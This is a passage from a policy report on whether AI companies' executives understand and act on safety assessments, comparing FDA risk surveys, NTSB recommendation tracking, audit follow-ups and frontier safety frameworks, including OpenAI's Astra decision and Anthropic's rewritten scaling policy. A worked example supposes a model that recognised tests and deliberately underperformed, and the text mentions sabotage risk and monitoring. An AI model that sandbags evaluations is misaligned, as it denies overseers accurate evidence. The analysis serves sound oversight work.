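A clearer document might make some of this testing unnecessary. The usability studies for *Evaluation Cards* have not yet been run, but *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short visual summary of an AI system's risks, benefits, data and safeguards with a conventional impact assessment report on the same system.

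The researchers recruited 235 people in the United States through an online research platform: 65 AI developers, 65 legal and compliance staff, and 105 members of the public chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and race. Each participant did the task twice, once with a card and once with a report, and the two documents described different systems. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in a supermarket car park. Developers and compliance staff wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system, while members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed it. The survey software blocked pasting from other sources.

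Two of the paper's authors then rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They agreed on 85 per cent of the emails and settled the others in discussion with the rest of the team. To earn a 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and use varied arguments on topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards.

Emails written from the card received an average rating of 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those written from the report. All three groups did better with the card: developers averaged 3.53 with the card and 2.17 with the report, compliance staff 3.59 and 2.31, and members of the public 2.92 and 1.91. All three were also faster with the card. Compliance staff, the slowest group, took about seven and a half minutes with the card and ten with the report. How much participants thought they knew about AI made no detectable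 difference to the ratings.

That is a large effect for a change of format, and it counts against the assumption that experts will get more out of the longer document. But the study has limits that matter for release decisions. The supermarket systems were invented, and no one's job or safety depended on the answer. The raters came from the team that designed the card. They did not know which document the writer of each email had read, but their criteria correspond closely to the sections of the card, which may have favoured people who had just read it. Most importantly, they scored how well participants argued and not whether the advice was right, so a fluent email could earn a 5 even if it recommended a system that should never have been built.

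The experiment also did not test whether readers understood how uncertain the claims were, and the 0-of-20 result is a concern on that point. Several participants felt the card was too simple for a complex decision, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues do not regard cards as a replacement for detailed reports, particularly where a company has to prove compliance with a rule. The natural next experiment would omit a serious caveat from the card, keep it in the report, and count how many readers of each make mistakes.

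### How medicines regulators check

Medicines regulators have long tested whether people understand warnings, with real products and on a large scale. When a drug carries a serious risk, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its manufacturer to run a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may include leaflets for patients, training for doctors, or limits on who can prescribe the drug. The manufacturer must report on how the programme is working after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. If one aim is to make doctors or patients aware of a risk, the report usually includes a survey of whether they are.

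FDA's *Survey Methodologies to Assess REMS Goals That Relate to Knowledge* (2019) gives the agency's advice on these surveys. The manufacturer first lists the key messages, such as the risk itself, the safe dose and the checks that patients need. Each respondent is scored as either knowing or not knowing each message. Before the survey, the manufacturer sets the share of respondents who must know each message for the programme to count as a success. In most cases, the FDA wants that share to be at least 80 per cent. The manufacturer also has to propose what it will do if the result falls short, such as improving its training materials.

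Respondents may not look at the leaflet or the training material during the survey, because it measures what they remember. The questionnaire should include plausible wrong answers and an "I don't know" option, and should instruct respondents to choose that option rather than guess. Some questions should require people to apply what they have learned. Respondents cannot return to earlier questions, and they see the correct answers only at the end. Doctors also say whether they were aware of each document, received it and read it, so the manufacturer can tell whether the material failed to reach them or they did not understand it.

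Most of this would transfer to an AI company. A question about the 0-of-20 result could include "the model cannot do these tasks" and "the model succeeds 14 per cent of the time" as wrong answers. The 80 per cent threshold would not transfer, because it describes a population. If eight members of a ten-person board understand a finding, the board has reached 80 per cent, but the chief executive may be one of the other two. An AI company would need a pass mark for each person, and enough questions to make passing by guesswork unlikely. Someone who guesses has a 50 per cent chance of getting a single true-or-false question right, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

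People who take a test repeatedly may learn the test rather than the subject. The FDA addresses this by excluding anyone who has already taken part in a survey on the same drug. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, objected that this would be difficult for old products and for rare diseases that only a few specialists treat, according to RAPS's *Industry calls for changes in two REMS guidances*. The problem is worse for an AI company, which has only one chief executive to test, but the company can change the questions. Barrett and colleagues would have the expert hold back the hypothetical changes until the test, and the decision maker would not know how many errors to look for. Some learning from repeated tests is welcome, because an executive who prepares by finding out what 20 failures do and do not establish has learned what the testers wanted her to know.

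An investigator who questions an executive months after a release finds out what the executive knows now. The executive may have forgotten what she understood at the time of the decision, or may have learned it from the newspapers after something went wrong. Written predictions and answers recorded before the decision avoid both problems, which is a reason to test then even if nobody expects to look at the results.

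### How well the surveys have worked

In a paper for a public workshop in 2012, FDA staff reviewed 144 assessments containing surveys that manufacturers had submitted for 105 drugs. They found problems with the methods in many of the surveys and concluded that most would not meet the standards of social science research, according to FDAnews' *REMS Evaluations Not Perfect, FDA Questions Assessment Methods*. The manufacturers were in effect assessing their own work, and an AI company that tested its own executives would be doing the same.

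Drug Topics' *OIG examines overall effectiveness of FDA's REMS program* (2013) describes a review by the inspector general of the US health department, which covered 99 programmes approved between 2008 and 2011. The review found a more basic failure in that some manufacturers had not submitted their assessment information, so the FDA could not know how well many of the programmes were reducing risk. Manufacturers were legally required to submit this information to a regulator that could approve or refuse their products. A voluntary scheme among AI developers would be unlikely to get more complete submissions.

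These findings are more than ten years old, and the survey plans that manufacturers submit have since become more rigorous, though weaknesses in study design remain. FDA's 2019 guidance was meant to help, but the agency still lists it as a draft. Under an internal procedure from 2024, FDA staff may require a new assessment plan if they receive too little information to tell whether a programme is meeting its goals. The procedure lists knowledge, safe use, patient outcomes and compliance as separate things to evaluate.

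The EU's guideline on reducing the risks of medicines, Module XVI of its good pharmacovigilance practices, similarly separates "process indicators" from "outcome indicators". Process indicators cover whether the warnings reached the right people, whether those people know what to do, and whether they do it. Outcome indicators cover whether patients come to less harm. A programme can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if harm falls because doctors have switched to a newer drug, the outcome indicator improves even if nobody has read the warning.

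A survey of Romanian pharmacists, *Awareness of Risk Minimization Measures for Valproate and Pregnancy Prevention Program Compliance* (2025), follows the European guideline. Valproate is an epilepsy drug that can seriously harm an unborn child, so regulators restrict its use by women who could become pregnant. Pharmacists reported whether they had received information about the pregnancy prevention programme, and those who had received none skipped the questions about reading it. Thirteen questions covered their awareness of the new restrictions, and others asked whether they followed the rules. The survey therefore measured delivery, knowledge and behaviour separately, but it relied on pharmacists' own reports for delivery and behaviour. A regulator would also need records of what happened at the counter, because a pharmacist who knows every restriction can still dispense the drug without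 a warning and report having followed the rules.

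## Tracing whether the assessment was used

A chief executive could pass every test of her understanding of an assessment, then ignore it and release the model exactly as she had planned. People who want to measure whether assessments are used start from cases like this. Developers carry out assessments to inform decisions, and a finding that an executive understands but leaves out of her reasoning does not protect anyone.

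They also argue on practical grounds that people who use a finding usually leave traces, such as a launch plan that changes between drafts, an email asking the testers for another run, or a budget for a new filter. An investigator can still read these a year later. If test results rarely affect releases, as some critics suspect, investigators should find few such traces.

### What counts as use

People who talk about the use of research often mean different things, as the sociologist Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, pointed out. Some of the uses she described solve a specific problem and others slowly change how people see a subject. Officials may also cite a study to defend a position they already hold, or commission one to put off a decision. Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, describe how people who evaluate public programmes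 came to sort such uses into three broad kinds:

- Direct use, which researchers call "instrumental": the finding shapes a particular decision. A company learns that its model helps beginners to grow viruses, and limits who can have it.
- Conceptual use: the finding changes how people think about the problem, without changing the decision in front of them. The company releases the model as planned, but its executives now take biological risk seriously and hire three virologists before the next one.
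- Symbolic use: people cite the finding to justify a choice they have already made, or cite the fact that an assessment is under way as a reason to do nothing yet.

The climatologist Shafer gives an example of direct use in *Defining Utilization*. The administration of George W. Bush sent the US National Academies of Sciences 13 questions about climate change. A panel answered each one, and the administration then reorganised its climate programmes. Shafer says cases this clear are rare. He reports Weiss's view that conceptual use affects policy more in the long run, and that direct use mostly concerns small, low-level decisions. If the same is true of AI companies, an investigator who looks only at the release that followed an assessment will miss much of the assessment's influence, which may appear two models later.

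Symbolic use of intelligence assessments is common enough to worry intelligence officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials of the most formal assessments that US agencies produce. The reviewers found that, with few exceptions, these assessments had not carried great weight in policy discussions, although customers had often used them to promote their own agendas. An executive who quotes an assessment only to defend a launch date she has already set has not used it in the sense that matters here, because the finding played no part in her reasoning.

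One organisation can make instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use of research at the same time. In *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials and concluded that all three kinds of use played a significant role in government agencies.

Direct use of an assessment does not guarantee a good result. In late 1990, US intelligence agencies expected a war against Iraq to last at least six months and cause many casualties. The Congressional Research Service recounts that several senators voted against authorising the war largely because of these assessments. The ground war was over in days, with relatively few American casualties. A former staff member blamed the fact that nobody had told the senators' committee about US capabilities such as stealth aircraft. The senators had used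 the assessments directly, so an investigator would have to look for the failure in what the agencies gave them.

### Seven stages from delivery to effect

Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky divided use into seven stages in 1980. The table lists the stages as Shafer summarises them, each with an invented example of a trace it might leave in an AI company.

| Stage | What happens | A possible trace |
|---|---|---|
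| Reception | The decision maker receives the report. | A dated delivery record |
| Cognition | She reads it. | Her questions to the testers |
| Reference | It changes how she sees the matter. | A risk summary that differs from her earlier one |
| Effort | She uses it to persuade others. | An email urging the board to limit the release |
| Adoption | A governing body adopts a recommendation. | Board minutes |
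| Implementation | Staff make it part of their work. | A working filter in the released model |
| Impact | The original problem changes. | Fewer users getting forbidden help with viruses |

The scale therefore runs from reach to outcome, and it separates steps that a simple question about use would combine. An analyst who stops at the first stage and counts delivery as use has assumed that her job ends when she sends the report. Stopping there is tempting because delivery records are so easy to find.

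In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) turned the stages into a questionnaire for people who produce research rather than those who receive it. They mailed the survey to academics at 55 Canadian universities in the winter of 1998 and analysed data on 1,129 scholars in six social science disciplines. They reduced the scale to six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. For each stage, researchers considered a statement about their own work, for example that the practitioners concerned had read and understood their reports.

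The main barrier was at the very bottom, between researchers who had not passed their results to practitioners and those who had. Landry and colleagues suggest cost as one explanation, because universities and funders rewarded researchers for publishing for other scholars and paid little towards reaching anyone else. Safety testers at an AI company have a reader waiting for their report, so the barrier should be lower for them. It may still exist for outside testers, or for a worried engineer who is not on the distribution list.

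Academics can't reliably report what practitioners understood, just as a company's testers couldn't reliably report what its chief executive understood. The meaning of "reference" on the scale also varies. In Shafer's summary it means that the reader changed her perspective, while in the Canadian questionnaire it means that practitioners cited the work. Citations are much easier to check, but practitioners can easily cite work that didn't change their minds.

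The scale has another problem when rejecting a recommendation may be the right decision. It places adoption above effort, and Landry and colleagues treat each stage as building on the one before. An executive who accepts a recommendation unread reaches adoption, while one who studies it for a week, argues about it with her colleagues and rejects it does not.

### How accident investigators follow up

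The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot require anyone to make changes. It can only make recommendations and press for action, so it developed a way to track the responses. NTSB's *Status Explanation* reports more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967.

An NTSB safety recommendation usually identifies a specific problem and a way to correct it, and investigators address it to the public or private body best able to act. Its first status is "Open—Await Response". Recipients have 90 days to reply, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and should state what they have done or will do and by when, according to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. NTSB staff evaluate the reply, the Board's members approve a status, and the recipient learns whether its plan is good enough. While a recommendation is open, the recipient should report progress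 at least once a year. Closing one usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB's final statuses record more than whether a recommendation was followed. The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what it asked, met the same aim in another way, or went further. "Unacceptable Action" covers recipients who disagree and will not change their position, as well as some who took too long. Recipients who never replied get a separate status. "Reconsidered" applies when the recipient refuses and persuades the Board, for instance by showing that the proposed change would not work or would create other problems. It also covers recipients who had already complied or were the wrong people to ask. The Board closes other recommendations because later events made them irrelevant or a newer recommendation replaced them.

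Not every agency distinguishes recipients who disagree with a recommendation from those who don't respond. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) gives both groups the same open status, counting a recipient as unresponsive after 270 days, so readers of its statistics cannot tell how many recipients are in each.

NTSB has claimed a success rate of almost 82 per cent, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, written when the total stood at about 12,100 recommendations. The figure is old, and any such rate depends on which recommendations are counted. In July 2019 NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations on its list of priorities. Recipients had done what it asked in four cases, found an acceptable alternative in one and exceeded the request in another. NTSB closed one of the other two as unacceptable and replaced the last with a newer recommendation.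 The success rate is 75 per cent if all eight are counted, or 86 per cent if the replaced recommendation is left out.

An average also hides large differences between recipients. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration received 1,396 of the 1,752 aviation recommendations the Board had issued since 2000. Nearly a quarter of those 1,396 either ended as unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. The two counts use different categories, so they don't show which regulator is worse, but neither matches the 82 per cent average.

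Tracking recommendations does not force anyone to act on them. US law requires some agencies to respond, including the pipeline and hazardous materials regulator, PHMSA, as its *Aviation Recommendations* explains, but they can refuse. NTSB issued 50 recommendations after investigating the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Six months later, it complained that many of the safety gaps were no closer to a solution, though it credited Congress with significant steps. The system still lets anyone see which recommendations are open and who is responsible for them.

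An AI company could copy most of this with little effort by giving each recommendation a number, a named recipient, a deadline and a status. The deadline would have to be shorter than 90 days, since the answer is needed before the release, but yearly updates would suit safeguards that engineers are still building. The Board's independence would be harder to copy, because a safety team works for the chief executive whose replies it would judge, while the Board does not work for the airlines. The statuses would be more credible if a committee of the company's board or an outside assessor assigned them.

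### One adopted, one refused, one unanswered

Suppose a company tests a model and finds that it helps beginners plan laboratory work with viruses. The testers also suspect that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. They make three recommendations. The chief executive adopts the first, rejects the second in a two-page memo and never answers the third.

| Recommendation | Response | Adopted? | Evidence of use? |
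|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the advanced biology functions only to vetted customers. | She agrees and orders the restriction. | Yes | Yes, unless she had planned it anyway |
| Delay the launch by six weeks for a larger trial with beginners. | She refuses, and gives her reasons. | No | Yes |
| Have an outside laboratory repeat the tests that the model may have recognised. | No reply. | No | None |

The adoption rate of one in three may understate how much the company used the assessment. In her memo, she accepts that the model helps beginners but argues that the trial would measure functions that the restriction will stop beginners from reaching. She will run the trial after the launch instead, and will withdraw the biology functions altogether if outside testers get past the restriction. Her argument may be wrong, and the testers could reply that restrictions can be bypassed and that six weeks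 is not long to wait. Still, the finding was part of her reasoning, and she would not have had to write the memo without it. By that measure, she used the assessment for at least two of the three recommendations, provided she had not already planned the restriction.

A second company might adopt the first recommendation without reading the other two, and its adoption rate would also be one in three. A third might accept all three because its biology functions were unfinished, its launch was six weeks late and it had already hired an outside laboratory. It would score three out of three, although the assessment had changed nothing. Ranking the companies by adoption rate would therefore put the third first and the other two in a tie.

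Adoption rates also give testers a bad incentive, because a safety team that wants a good score will learn to recommend what the executives were going to do anyway. Reporting the counts separately (one adopted, one refused with reasons, one unanswered) weakens that incentive and draws attention to the unanswered recommendation. The lack of an answer is more worrying than the refusal, because that recommendation was about whether anyone could trust the test results.

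A refusal to follow a recommendation should count as use of the assessment only if it responds to the finding. An executive could write "We considered the recommendation carefully and decided not to proceed" without opening the report, so that statement would not qualify. She should restate the finding correctly and explain what outweighs it. Commercial reasons can qualify if she is frank about the risk she is accepting in exchange. Whether she weighed those reasons sensibly against the risk is a separate question about the quality of her decision, so an investigator should not mark a refusal as "not used" merely because he disagrees with it.

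NTSB's statuses make a slightly different distinction. The testers would close the second recommendation as "Reconsidered" if they found the memo convincing and as "Unacceptable" if they did not, but the chief executive would have used the finding in both cases.

### Records without influence

The main objection is that an organisation can produce records of use even if the assessment did not influence its decisions. An executive who settled the launch date in January can still sign a thoughtful memo about the assessment in March. A secretary can paste "the board considered the assessment" into the minutes of every meeting. Symbolic use and direct use can therefore leave identical records. If regulators begin to reward such records, companies will have a motive to produce more of them.

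Records can also miss an assessment's influence. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) lists "safety actions", many of them changes that companies and transit agencies made after investigators had raised a problem. For example, after a streetcar derailed near Boston, investigators could not establish why the operator had driven too fast through a switch, because the car had no cameras. They explained to the transit authority why such cameras matter, and it began installing them on all its streetcars. At an AI company, a tester might informally mention a weak filter to an engineer, who fixes it before the final report is written. The report would then have no reason to recommend the fix, and a count of adopted recommendations would omit a useful effect of the assessment.

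When paperwork is unreliable, one alternative is to test the product again. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini did this in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In an earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin. The auditors told the companies and then named them publicly. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

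| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates close to those of the other three before the audit. This is good evidence, though not proof, that public naming had an effect, and it doesn't depend on meeting minutes. The first audit had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The auditors also did not choose the companies at random. The named companies knew what kind of test to expect, and a better score on the same photographs need not mean equal progress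 on other faces.

These results are old, and the products have changed since. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on the related task of matching faces. Many still produced more false matches for some groups than for others, often by a factor of 10 to 100, though the best showed little difference. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex. By then the companies were also responding to protests about policing and to the prospect of new laws, so it is much harder to say how much the audit influenced these decisions.

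Repeat testing would suit some dangerous-capability findings. If testers report that users can get past a filter, an outsider can try again after the release to see whether the company has fixed the filter. But this method detects only changes to the product, so it couldn't distinguish the executive who refused the six-week delay for good reasons from one who had never heard of it.

### Writing down the plan first

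A better remedy is to record the intended decision before the assessment arrives. The executive writes down the planned release date, who will get the model, which safeguards will apply, and how likely she thinks she is to stick to this plan. The board's secretary, or someone else who does not report to her, keeps the dated note. After reading the assessment, the executive records her decision and her reasons, and an investigator can compare this record with the earlier note.

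In the invented company, suppose the executive wrote on 1 March that she would release every function to everyone on 1 April, and put the chance of this at 90 per cent. She received the assessment on 10 March and restricted the biology functions on 15 March. This change from her plan is evidence that the finding influenced her. If her note had already included the restriction, her agreement with the first recommendation would be very weak evidence of influence. The refusal would then be better evidence that she used the assessment, even though it counts as a failure in an adoption rate.

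When the plan stays the same, the estimate of likelihood can help show whether the assessment was used. If an executive's confidence drops from 90 to 60 per cent and she still releases the model, but with closer monitoring, she has taken the finding into account. If her confidence does not change, she may have expected the result, and a board member could ask what result would have changed her confidence.

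A plan can change for reasons other than the assessment. A rival may have launched a similar model on 12 March, so the investigator needs a list of what else happened in those two weeks. Comparing many releases would help, but AI companies don't release major models often enough to settle the question quickly. As with the model that failed all 20 tasks, 20 releases without a changed plan would not prove that assessments have no effect.

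The first note should be written before testing begins, with dated updates afterwards, because testing can go on for weeks and executives hear rumours of the results. A plan written the day before the final report may already reflect most of what is in it. An executive could also write down a reckless plan she never meant to follow, so that she later appears to have listened to the assessment. The investigator can check the note against commitments that cost money, such as customer contracts, rented servers and advertising. If the company had booked a launch event for vetted laboratories only, a note about releasing the model to everyone would not be credible.

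Writing the plan down might also make an executive more attached to it, since people dislike being seen to change their minds. The note does not bind her, and asking for a probability rather than a promise should reduce the pressure to stick to the plan, as should keeping the note sealed until after the decision. A company could test whether the notes have this effect by having executives write them for a randomly chosen half of its releases. It could then use contracts and launch schedules, which exist with or without a note, to check whether executives who wrote notes changed their plans less often.

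## Fixing the decision rule in advance

An executive who writes down her plan before the assessment arrives can still depart from it afterwards. A company can bind her more tightly by deciding, before anyone tests the model, how it will respond to each possible result. For example, it can commit to adding particular safeguards or stopping work if the tests show a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic calls such promises "if-then" commitments.

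If a company fixes its decision rule in advance, the decision depends less on how well a busy chief executive reads a report in the week of a launch. People with more time have already worked out what a result should lead to, before knowing which launch it would delay. A reviewer's job is also easier, because she can check whether the model crossed the threshold and, if it did, whether the company did what it had promised, without reconstructing anyone's reasoning from minutes and emails.

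A decision rule can also account for statistical uncertainty, so that nobody has to explain confidence limits to the board. For example, a company could decide in advance to treat any model as capable of certain laboratory work unless the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is below 5 per cent. A model that failed all 20 tasks in a test would then count as capable, because the upper limit would still be about 14 per cent. Even if the model failed every task, testers would need at least 59 independent tasks to bring the limit below 5 per cent, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

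This rule rewards thorough testing, but it also produces false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would solve at least one of the 59 tasks in about 45 per cent of such tests, and would then be restricted despite being well below the company's limit. Companies' published rules are much looser.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Until the company has specified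 which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, its published rule is to halt further development.

OpenAI's leaders keep some discretion. They judge whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. They may also lower the required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, they must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

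Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and mostly uses a single level for each risk rather than a series of steps, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It links these levels to standards for protecting a model against theft and explains each link. It is less definite about misuse, listing safeguards it "may include". For models that might pursue goals of their own, it describes the levels as exploratory and doesn't say how much risk it would accept. An outsider could therefore predict Google DeepMind's security measures fairly well, but not whether it would release a model.

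Anthropic's policy had the best-known promise to stop, until the company removed it in February 2026.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

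OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access to people who defend computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing took roughly an extra 20 per cent of the computing power used to run them.

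One of the new controls is a decision rule. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that it is dangerous.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". A strict reviewer would say that all further development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written its Critical standard. A lenient reviewer would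 accept the August security requirements as that standard, so work that met them could continue. The lenient reviewer could add that OpenAI did not formally place Astra at Critical until September, when the new controls were already in use.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after saying it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical, OpenAI had still not made the update. The two-week pause doesn't show how much the threshold influenced OpenAI either, because it also followed the Hugging Face breach. The company might have paused after the breach even if Astra had scored badly on every cyber test.

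The finding required judgement. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's published account of the expert tests describes one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough, and it chose the more cautious answer.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

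Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first framework of this kind, in September 2023. If a model passed a stated capability level, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If it could not have them ready in time, it would pause. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) regards the original rule as a partial success. The company built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons to meet the third safety level, which it put into force in May 2025. Other companies adopted similar policies. But the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic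 supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Anthropic's other reasons include slow federal action on AI safety and the concern that it might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. As an example, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described RAND's own top standard for protecting models against theft as "currently not possible". Semafor adds that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

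Another of the company's reasons is especially awkward for anyone who wants to rely on thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it. A rule of this kind can distort the assessment it depends on, because the people judging the evidence know what an unwelcome finding would oblige the company to do.

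The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public, non-binding safety goals and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic has thus replaced part of a rule with a duty to publish its reasoning. Reviewers can now read more of that reasoning, but they have fewer commitments to check.

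thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the reaction of outsiders who follow the company closely. Many believe that it broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused more of an outcry than publishing a report which admits that the risk is too high. They also object that Anthropic still largely marks its own work, and that a company which sees the problem as one of collective action ought to push harder for regulation.

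Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably as they studied it, particularly because they think the Risk Reports and the list of safety goals make the company more transparent. The lost promise also worried them less because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and because they had already thought it unlikely that the company would really pause. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but in making it they also concede that many people had relied on a rule that was much weaker than it looked.

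A reviewer who checks only whether a model has crossed a threshold can miss a change to the threshold itself. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had, however, published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the old threshold.

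By August, the two companies seemed to have switched positions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. That lets it act as OpenAI did, but gives outsiders no way to predict whether it will.

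### Grading the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

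Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54. The group deliberately set a demanding standard, so the differences between criteria are more informative than the totals. The table shows the criteria most directly relevant to decisions.

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Other scores |
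|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Nine companies scored 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | The median was 0% |
| A go/no-go procedure for developing and releasing models | Six companies, 75% | Only xAI and Cohere scored below 50% |
| A procedure for escalating problems | NVIDIA, 75% | Five companies scored 10% or less |
| A policy of stopping if safeguards fall short | Four companies, 50% | Eight companies scored 25% or less |

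Most companies explain fairly well who decides on a release and on what basis, but they are much vaguer about stopping, which is the promise a reviewer would most want to check. Seven of the 12, including OpenAI, also scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks name nobody inside the company to check independently whether decision makers followed the rules. G42's high mark for its risk committee warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

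No company gave a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1 per cent on successful attempts to trick the model. This makes OpenAI's figures for Astra hard to interpret. *Path to Astra* gives the share of forbidden cyber requests that the model refused, but not the minimum that would have been acceptable. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have had one internally, but outsiders can see only that the share rose.

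The grades measure companies' written policies, not whether companies followed them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. A company can also earn points for a threshold that is far too high. The study graded Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so Anthropic's score for a policy of stopping no longer describes what the company promises. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own practice than to holding it to account.

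### Laws, auditors and an accord

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

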